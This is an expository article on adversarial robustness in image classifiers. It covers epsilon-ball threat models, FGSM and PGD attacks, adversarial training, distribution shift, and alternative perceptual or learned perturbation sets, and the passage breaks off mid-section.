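# Adversarial vulnerability as distribution shift and as a property of features: alternatives to the pixel-space epsilon-ball

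## Adversarial examples, pixel distance and distribution shift

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a machine learning model to fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered without changing the correct answer. Most of what researchers know about it comes from image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Robustness is usually defined geometrically, as giving the correct answer even when every pixel may change by a small fixed amount. One alternative account treats adversarial examples as the worst case of a change in the data, and another traces them to the patterns that models learn and the way networks store them.

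### Loss, accuracy and one altered image

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. Researchers commonly scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, as Carlini and Wagner do in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The classifier computes a probability for each label and predicts the most probable one. A loss function scores these probabilities against the correct label. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

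Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower the average loss over the training images. Developers then measure test accuracy, the share of correct answers on images kept out of training. The two sets of images usually come from the same source, so test accuracy estimates the network's performance only on images of the same kind.

A network with high test accuracy can still misclassify images after changes that people can hardly see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network return a wrong label of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. AlexNet, for example, classified a series of photographs correctly but labelled the altered versions "ostrich", though people could hardly tell them from the originals. The paper called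 such images adversarial examples. The field still uses the term for an input that someone deliberately alters so that a model gets it wrong, although its correct label has not changed.

The most familiar case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moved each of its numbers up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and so changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another network of the period. The new label was "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. To decide which way to move each number they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. Taking one step of size ε in the harmful direction everywhere is the fast gradient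 sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors also explained how such small changes can matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 numbers, so with ε at 0.007 the sum grows by more than a thousand times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though nonlinear, are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply.

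### Measuring a change in pixels

Calling a change "small" requires a measure of size, usually an ℓp norm. For example, if a grey image of three pixels has the values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) and an altered version has the values (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), the difference is (0.03, −0.04, 0).

The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Here it is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single difference, ignoring its sign, which here is 0.04. If all three pixels had risen by 0.04, the ℓ∞ norm would still be 0.04, but the ℓ2 norm would be about 0.07. Unlike the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ norm doesn't depend on how many pixels change by that amount.

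An epsilon-ball is the set of all inputs x′ within distance ε of the original input x, so that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. With the ℓ∞ norm and ε = 0.04, the ball around the three-pixel image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) is a cube in which the first value ranges from 0.46 to 0.54, the second from 0.16 to 0.24 and the third from 0.76 to 0.84. With the ℓ2 norm, it is a round ball.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, set the budgets that most papers now use. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ε is 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, ε is 4/255 for ℓ∞. Neither CIFAR-10 ball contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7, well outside the ℓ2 ball. Changing a single number by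 half its range stays within the ℓ2 ball, but is about sixteen times the change that the ℓ∞ ball allows.

The epsilon-ball is a perturbation set, meaning a set of altered versions of an input on which the model must still be right. A threat model is broader and specifies what an attacker may change, by how much, and what they know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises assuming that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, because a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the attacker learns the secret.

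### Attacking and training inside the ball

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made many small steps the standard attack, under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). For an ℓ∞ ball it runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point inside the ball around the original image.
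2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point, holding the network's weights fixed.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any value that has left the ball to the nearest edge (the projection), then go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

The update is xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. Despite its name, the attack increases the loss, which is equivalent to minimizing the negated loss by gradient descent. In the three-pixel image, with ε = 0.04 and α = 0.02, suppose the current point is (0.51, 0.18, 0.83) and the gradient's signs are plus, minus, plus. The step gives (0.53, 0.16, 0.85), and the projection lowers the last value to 0.84.

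This climb is not guaranteed to reach the highest loss in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks there. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found peaks of nearly the same height every time. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would do little better, though the search could have missed a rare, much higher peak.

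The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form, as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images and labels, δ is the change to the image, and S is the set of allowed changes. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, which PGD solves approximately, and the developer's problem is the outer minimum. Each training step attacks the current batch of images with PGD, then updates the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. The next step computes new attacks against the updated weights. Danskin's theorem justifies taking the weight gradient at the worst point found. Its conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

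In their experiments, a network trained without adversarial examples classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% under the one-step attack with ε at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered test accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network scored 56.1% under the one-step attack and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, with ε at 8/255.

The figure of 45.8% is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within a stated perturbation set. The ideal measure would count only the images that the model classifies correctly at every point of the set, but Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is NP-hard for ℓp balls, even for networks with a single layer. A better attack might succeed where those tried have failed, so attacks can only give an upper bound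 on the ideal figure. RobustBench therefore uses AutoAttack, which runs four different attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed on. Scores have risen since 2017, to 75.28% for the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) and 62.3% for the best of four ImageNet networks that Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026).

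The ε-ball is the standard largely because it is convenient. It is defined exactly, so anyone can refute a claim of robustness by finding one point in the ball that the model gets wrong, and Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim must be refutable to be scientific. The ball is also easy to optimise over, since projecting onto an ℓ∞ ball only requires clipping each number to its range. Certification methods can prove that no point in the ball changes the model's answer, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, though the bound is often far below the true value. Finally, as long as ε is small, researchers can assume that the correct label is the same throughout the ball, without inspecting and relabelling the altered images. Carlini and colleagues recommend the ball as a useful exercise but call it "highly limited" as a picture of real attackers.

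### When the data change

Classifiers also fail without an attacker. Mądry and Kolter begin *Adversarial Robustness*, a tutorial on attacks and defences, by observing that people use machine learning on distributions other than those they trained it on. A distribution here specifies how often each combination of image and label occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the training distribution and the distribution met in use.

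*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies fifteen kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur, snow and sensor noise, to ImageNet test photographs at five levels of severity. A corruption is a random or fixed degradation of an image that is not aimed at any model. For fog, a program draws a different bank of fog over each photograph. Every classifier is tested on the same corrupted images and its score is an average over them, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst point that an attack can find for that particular classifier.

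A network can be far more vulnerable to worst-case changes than to average ones. When Szegedy and colleagues altered handwritten digits to defeat a given network, a typical pixel change of about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

The data distribution can also shift while every image stays clear. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), which uses the same dataset. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images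 show a waterbird on land.

A network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.3% accuracy on test images mixed in the same proportions as the training set. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, its accuracy was 60.0%, where guessing would give 50%. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the rare combinations, so the problem was a failure to generalize to new images. The background is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but not in every setting where the model is used. Because the images are composites, the experimenters could vary the background independently of the bird, which ordinary photographs would not have allowed, but the images are somewhat less realistic.

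No epsilon-ball of the usual size would expose this failure, because swapping a lake for a forest changes thousands of pixels by large amounts and leaves the two pictures far apart under either norm. Sagawa and colleagues instead trained on the loss of whichever group was doing worst and stopped training early, which raised worst-group accuracy to 86.0%. A comparison in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports 91.4% for the same approach. This training protects against the shift its designers had in mind, but may not protect against many others. In a test described in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most methods lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the minority group was changed.

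### Two questions, and two meanings of "feature"

Researchers often treat adversarial attacks and distribution shifts as separate subjects. Robey's (2024) dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, for example, covers them in separate parts. Two questions arise in both subjects, and either could be the starting point.

One view is that robustness is a matter of specifying which changes a model should withstand. Researchers who take this view try to define the right set of altered images or distributions, then train and test the model against the worst member of that set. The epsilon-ball is one such set of images, and mixtures of the four Waterbirds groups in any proportions are one such set of distributions.

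Someone who starts by asking what in the data or the network causes the failure would say that defending against any fixed set of perturbations addresses only symptoms. Adversarial training can raise accuracy inside the epsilon-ball without explaining why the ordinary network was so easy to fool, and a new kind of perturbation may then fool the new network too.

Explanations of adversarial vulnerability rely heavily on the word "feature", which the literature uses in two senses. In the data sense, a feature is a function of the input that may correlate with the label, such as the share of blue pixels around the edge of a photograph. This feature exists whether or not any network uses it, and in Waterbirds it would probably predict the label fairly well. Spurious features are features in this sense.

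In the network sense, a feature is a direction in a layer's activations that represents some property. The activations are the numbers the layer produces for a given image, and together they form a point in a space with one dimension per unit in the layer. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) approximate the activations h as a sum, h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, where each v is the direction for one property and each a is the strength of that property in the image. If a network has a direction for "water in the background", two images that differ mainly in their background should have activations that differ by roughly a multiple of that direction.

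The definition refers to directions because a property need not have its own unit. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that the images that most strongly activate a random direction in a layer resemble one another about as much as those that most strongly activate a single unit. A property such as the watery background can be a feature in both senses, but neither sense implies the other. For example, a pattern may predict the label in the data even if a particular network has no direction for it.

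## When a small pixel change is the wrong test

Robust accuracy inside an epsilon-ball measures how secure a classifier is only if three premises hold. First, every image in the ball must have the same correct label as the image at its centre. Second, every change that preserves the correct label must stay inside the ball. Third, real attackers must make only changes that preserve the correct label.

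Researchers have mostly taken these premises on trust. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which measured changes with pixel norms. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had, and another fifth assumed without giving evidence that the norms match human perception.

### Images in the ball with a new label

In an invariance-based adversarial example, the correct label changes but the model's answer doesn't, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for such images inside the epsilon-ball. Their simplest illustration is a classifier that assigns every image to the same class. No perturbation can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust on images of that class, but it misclassifies all other images.

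They also describe a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black (0) or white (1), with a threshold of 0.5. Nearly all pixels in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, are already close to 0 or 1, so the rounding undoes most changes smaller than 0.5 and makes the classifier very robust under the ℓ∞ norm. But suppose an attacker with ε = 0.4 dims one stroke of a digit from 1 to 0.6 and draws a new stroke elsewhere at 0.4. A person sees two grey strokes of similar brightness and may well read a different digit. The classifier rounds the old stroke up to 1 and the new one down to 0, which restores the original image, so its prediction doesn't change.

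In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured how often alterations within a set limit on pixel changes alter what people see. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted the training images of other classes, picked the one closest to the test digit, and changed the test digit's pixels to match it as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on the same new digit.

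The program succeeded on 21% of the digits with ε at 0.3 and on 37% with ε at 0.4. The researcher working by hand succeeded on 26% and 88%. When the program could instead change a few pixels by any amount, it succeeded on 55%, changing about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so they were not simply careless.

Robust networks did worse than undefended ones on the relabelled digits. At ε = 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained for that ball never agreed with it. The comparison uses few digits, but every robust model the team tried did worse than the undefended network at both budgets.

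Adversarial training produces this error because it penalises a network for changing its answer anywhere in the ball, including on images that now show a different digit. Let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that gives a particular image a new correct label. If ε is below ε\*, every image in the ball keeps its correct label and the training objective is sound. If ε is above ε\*, a network that is robust over the whole ball must misclassify the images in it whose correct label has changed, so making the network more robust also makes it wrong about more of them. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with values of ε from 0 to 0.4, robust accuracy in the usual sense rose with ε while agreement with the human labellers fell. Even with ε below 0.1, an adversarially trained network did worse on these digits than an undefended one.

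Even a correct mathematical proof that a network's answer will stay the same doesn't help when the right answer has changed. One of the networks came with a proof that, for at least 87% of test digits, it would give the original label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label on 96% of the program's images, but it matched the human labels on only 63% of them and on only 12% of the hand-made images.

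Such a network can still score well on ordinary test digits because the people who compiled MNIST centred and straightened them, so images halfway between two digits are rare. In such tidy data, features (in the data sense) that have little to do with a digit's identity can predict it. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts an 8 fairly well, even when every pixel may change by up to 0.4. Rotating and shifting the digits during training made robust networks agree with people more often, though those trained for large epsilon-balls still did worse than the undefended network.

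The usual budgets for photographs are about a tenth of the MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4. At these smaller sizes, the assumption that a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged is much closer to true, but still not quite true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network to a robust accuracy of 73.71% at the standard budget of 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the network had got wrong. The team judged 727 of them, about 7% of the test set, invalid because the labellers could not reliably recognise the original object.

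In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same new answer as the network. The benchmark counts that answer as an error, although it is arguably right. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. If people could correctly label all the images that the network got right, average human accuracy under this attack would be about 90%, so a perfect score is not a sensible target. However, only three people, all from the research team, labelled the images, and other benchmarks may contain more or fewer invalid images.

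People can notice a change that doesn't alter the label, and even changes within the standard epsilon-ball may be visible. In the human trials of *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people often spotted changes of 8/255. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers that read ballots, found changes of that size imperceptible but changes of 16/255 noticeable.

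### Harmless changes outside the ball

Shrinking the ball makes the label premise more plausible but the coverage premise less plausible, because many harmless changes produce large differences in pixel values. For example, if a white bar two pixels wide and four tall sits on a black background, each row through the bar has pixel values 0, 1, 1, 0. Moving the bar one pixel to the right changes them to 0, 0, 1, 1. Two pixels in each of the four rows change by 1, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the ℓ2 distance is √8, or about 2.8. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible. Both distances are far beyond the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

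Painting the bar black instead of shifting it changes eight pixels from 1 to 0, so the ℓ2 distance is again √8. Any ℓ2 ball large enough to include the one-pixel shift therefore also includes an image with no bar, so enlarging the ball to satisfy the coverage premise violates the label premise.

The same thing happens in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Conversely, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives examples of slightly rotated or shifted 32-by-32 photographs that lie at least 15.83 from their originals in ℓ2, more than thirty times the usual budget.

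A better distance would place every image that shares the original's label closer to it than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Perceptual distances, such as the comparison of network activations in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), can improve on pixel norms but are therefore unlikely to be perfect.

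Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested how much harmless changes outside the ball matter in practice. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, they let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about a tenth of its width, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. People would notice a 30-degree tilt but still recognise a dog. The attacker chooses only three numbers, an angle and two shifts, so a program can try a grid of them. The researchers used 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, or 775 versions of every image. They compared this search with a single random change, the worst of ten random changes, and an attack that follows the gradient of the loss. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ordinarily trained networks.

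| Dataset | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of ten | Gradient attack | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |

Ten random choices of angle and shift lowered accuracy more than the gradient attack, which needs full access to the network. Gradient attacks work well inside an epsilon-ball, but as a function of angle and shift, the loss has many low peaks and flat stretches where gradient ascent gets stuck. An evaluation that used only gradient attacks would have greatly overstated these networks' robustness.

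Rotating or shifting a picture can cause errors even when no part of it leaves the frame. Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, using networks trained on such images. A grid search over rotations and shifts still cut accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST, a network trained this way had 1.2% accuracy under the grid search, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 6.0% and 2.8%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts worked much better. Combined with a majority vote over several random versions of each test image, it raised accuracy under the grid search to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The networks could learn to withstand most of these changes,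 at least on the two smaller datasets, when training included them.

Defenders of the ball reply that nobody meant it to contain every harmless change. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, likewise describe robustness in the ball as necessary but not sufficient. This answers the coverage objection well, because if a realistic perturbation set contains the ball, every failure in the ball is also a failure in the larger set. But we then learn little from success in the ball, as the MNIST network's 1.2% shows.

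The same reply doesn't work against the label objection. If the ball contains images whose correct label differs from the original's, a classifier has to change its answer inside the ball to be right, so robustness over the whole ball can't be necessary for anything we want.

### Attackers with other options

The attacker premise is about people's motives and opportunities. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined it by treating attack and defence as a game and asking where its rules come from. Under the standard rules, the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may change it only within a small ball. The paper sorts attackers by what they may submit, from most to least restricted.

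| What the attacker may submit | Who chooses the starting point | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| The given image, with a change that no person can detect | Chance | None that the paper found compelling |
| The given image, with any change that preserves its content | Chance | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match illegally |
| Anything that looks like a real input | The attacker | Getting a banned person past face recognition and guards |
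| Anything that carries the required content | The attacker | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | The attacker | Unlocking a stolen phone |

In the boxing example, the attacker wants to evade a program that detects copyrighted video. The viewers want the attacker to succeed, and they will accept cropping, a thick border or a recording of a television screen as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already use these tricks, and none of them is a small change in pixels.

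The face recognition example has no starting image. Several people on a building's banned list need to get any one of the group inside. Cameras look for their faces, while guards who don't know them watch for odd behaviour. Any of them may try, wearing any disguise that looks natural and leaves most of the face uncovered. The guards never see the undisguised face, so its distance from the disguised one doesn't matter.

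The most common example papers gave for the standard rules was a self-driving car misreading a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could cover the sign or knock it over. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model, and a car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" argues that anyone who studies a set of rules for the sake of security should give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. It found no such example in which a change had to be undetectable. Many attackers would benefit from being less noticeable, but if a subtle change failed, they could try a cruder one or start from a different image. Ballot tampering may be a better case, because the attacker has reason to fear that officials will inspect the ballots.

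Gilmer and colleagues also propose a simple check on any claim of improved security, the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary images and waits for a mistake. Adversarial training often makes this attack easier. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues makes such mistakes more than two and a half times as often as their undefended one. Their MNIST network had at the time resisted every attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, but its accuracy fell to zero when Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background around each digit, without limiting the size of the change. A cruder attack, which drew a random line across the digit, needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

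Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this and explained why in a separate subsection. He argued that accuracy on ordinary test images is not a reliable guide to security, because an attacker can repeat an error that is easy to find, however rare such errors are among all possible images. He also argued that developers should weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often they expect attacks. In one comparison, a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

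Later evidence mostly supports the doubts about attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks and found some that academics had staged without malice and others that would not have served a real attacker's goals. In network security, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites joint work in which industry and academic researchers could not identify any attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about intrusion attacks. However, successful intruders rarely publish their methods, so the lack of known cases is only moderate evidence against such attacks.

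The necessary-condition reply is weaker here than against the coverage objection, because a real attacker may be unable to make the changes the ball allows. Someone who can edit an image file can set each pixel, but Carlini and colleagues note that in fields such as malware detection, the attacker may struggle to work out which features the model receives. A failure that requires precise control of those features might never occur in practice.

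A better reply is that security is only one reason to study robustness. Carlini and colleagues also want to measure how far machine vision is from human vision and to find rare failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search might find it quickly. Neither purpose requires a realistic attacker, and Gilmer and colleagues exempt such research from their criticism.

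Another argument for the ball is that it provides a clean test problem. Goodfellow and the other inventors of the fast gradient sign method intended the ball as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions optimised the score directly and did not carry over. Rando and colleagues instead stress that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and they see little hope for vaguer problems, such as preventing harmful answers from language models, if researchers can't make progress where success has an exact definition. Jacobsen and colleagues also call robustness in the ball a useful benchmark task. The argument for the ball as a test problem doesn't depend on the coverage or attacker premises, but it does depend on the label premise, because a benchmark that marks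 correct answers as errors isn't clean.

Certifying robustness requires a perturbation set with an exact mathematical description, which the ε-ball provides and "any change that preserves the content" does not. A certificate for a small ball guarantees robustness to a limited set of changes, whether or not an attacker would keep to them. Its value depends on ε being small enough that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball, which the proof can't establish.

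## Perturbations defined by perception or meaning

Adversarial training can use any perturbation set S(x) around an image x that a program can search. Several groups have therefore kept the worst case for each image but replaced the epsilon-ball with a set based on human perception, a physical change such as snow, the data or the meaning of a picture. Many of these sets contain pixel changes far beyond the usual limits, so researchers need another reason to believe that the correct label stays the same.

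### Distances computed from a network's activations

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi start, in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, from an ideal set that nobody can compute: all alterations of an image that people cannot perceive. Two images that look identical have the same correct label, so the label premise holds by definition. To approximate this set they use a distance called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares the activations that two images produce inside an image classifier:

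1. Run both images through a convolutional network, whose layers produce a grid of positions with several activations at each.
2. At each position, scale the activations so that their squares add up to 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join the values from all layers into one long list, φ(x), and take the ℓ2 distance between the two lists.

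The distance is then d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂. Suppose one position has the activations (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the altered one. Step 2 turns them into (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are about 0.28 apart. A layer with 100 positions contributes 0.28 to the distance if every position changes this way, and 0.028 if only one does.

The neural perceptual threat model allows every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. The paper's strongest attack maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty, λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε), which is zero inside the bound and grows with the distance beyond it. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack for the inner maximum.

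To check the distance against human vision, Laidlaw and colleagues showed online workers an original image and an altered one for a second each, with a short blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They altered the images with seven attacks, each at three strengths. The workers called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. An attack's average distance, computed with AlexNet, correlated closely with the share of its pairs that workers called different (r = 0.94). The workers did not say what the images showed, so the study tested whether people could see a change, but not whether the change altered the correct label.

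Training on the perceptual set gave some protection against attacks not used in training. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the team tried five other attacks on each test image: ℓ∞ changes, ℓ2 changes, small warps, recolouring and changes to the JPEG encoding. The best perceptually trained network withstood all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the best network without perceptual training, which had trained on ℓ2 attacks. Perceptual training lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 72.6%, from 89.1% for an undefended network. The perceptually trained networks were also far from robust over the set they had trained on, as no ImageNet-100 network scored above 2.4% under the strongest perceptual attack.

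This threat model is somewhat circular. Adversarial examples exist because small changes to an image can cause large, misleading changes in a network's activations, yet the threat model uses a network's activations to measure how small a change is. The allowed set therefore leaves out attacks that people cannot see if they move the activations a long way. It also includes visible changes that barely move the activations, even though the changed image may need a new label, and an attacker with access to the measuring network's gradients can search for such images.

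The problem is worst when the classifier under attack is also used to measure the distance, which the paper calls a self-bounded attack. The classifier's output depends on its activations, so the changes that affect the output most tend to fall outside the set. In self-bounded training, the network could in principle lower its loss without becoming more robust, by becoming more sensitive to harmless changes and so shrinking the set.

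Laidlaw and colleagues reduced this risk by using a separate AlexNet with fixed weights to measure distance in their evaluation. The network that scored 32.5% had measured distance with its own activations during training, but its gains were real, because it also did well against five attacks that don't use LPIPS. The human study also included images from the perceptual attacks themselves. But AlexNet is the network that Szegedy and colleagues caused to misclassify images as ostriches. The correlation of 0.94 is also between averages over whole attacks, so the distance could still allow individual images that people would label differently.

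### Sets learned from examples

No simple formula describes how a street looks under snow, but a generative model, a network that produces images, can learn the change from examples. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, define a learned perturbation set as

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Here g is the generator and z is a latent code, a list of numbers that determines which version of the change the generator produces. The set is still the image of a ball, but the ball contains codes instead of pixel changes.

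Their generator learns from pairs of clean and corrupted versions of the same image. An encoder network maps both images to a code, and the generator reconstructs the corrupted image from the code and the clean image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises codes far from those that another network predicts from the clean image alone. This keeps the useful codes close together, so a ball of moderate size covers them.

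Wong and Kolter propose two tests of a learned set. The "necessary subset" test checks whether the set contains an image close to each real corrupted image. The "sufficient likelihood" test checks whether codes drawn at random tend to produce images like the real ones. They prove that good training makes a set do well on both. Neither test uses the label. A set containing every possible image would pass the necessary subset test, and a set in which one code in a thousand erased the object would score only slightly worse on the sufficient likelihood test.

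For CIFAR-10, the generator was trained on twelve corruptions, including fog and blur, at their highest severity. The table gives the accuracy of several networks in per cent. The held-out column covers three kinds of corruption that were not used to train the generator. For the last two columns, an attacker searched the learned set for the worst code within a radius that covers half or three quarters of the codes for real corrupted images.

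| Training | Clean images | Held-out corruptions | Worst code, ε = 3.9 | Worst code, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ ball | 89.7 | 80.3 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| On the real corrupted images | 90.6 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| On random codes | 94.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| On the worst codes found | 94.6 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

The networks in the bottom two rows have an advantage in the last two columns, because the same generator produced their training images and the attacks. The held-out corruptions are a more independent test, and on them training with the learned set still beat training on the real corrupted images by about five points. Searching for the worst code instead of drawing one at random added only 0.3 points on the held-out corruptions, but 12.2 points against the stronger attack.

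Wong and Kolter also learned changes in lighting from photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lights. The task was to label the material in each part of a scene. Compared with training on the real photographs, adversarial training on these learned changes raised accuracy under the worst lighting from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered accuracy under ordinary lighting changes from 45.2% to 41.7%.

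Collecting matched pairs is often impractical, since few people photograph the same street sign from the same spot in sun and in snow. Robey avoids the need for pairs by giving the generator one pile of sunny images and another of snowy ones. The generator learns to separate an image's content from its weather, so that it can keep the content of a sunny picture and draw it with different amounts of snow. Training then solves

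min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

where G is the generator, δ is now a code for the weather and Δ is the set of allowed codes. The generator's own weights stay fixed while the classifier learns. One version of the training loop works as follows:

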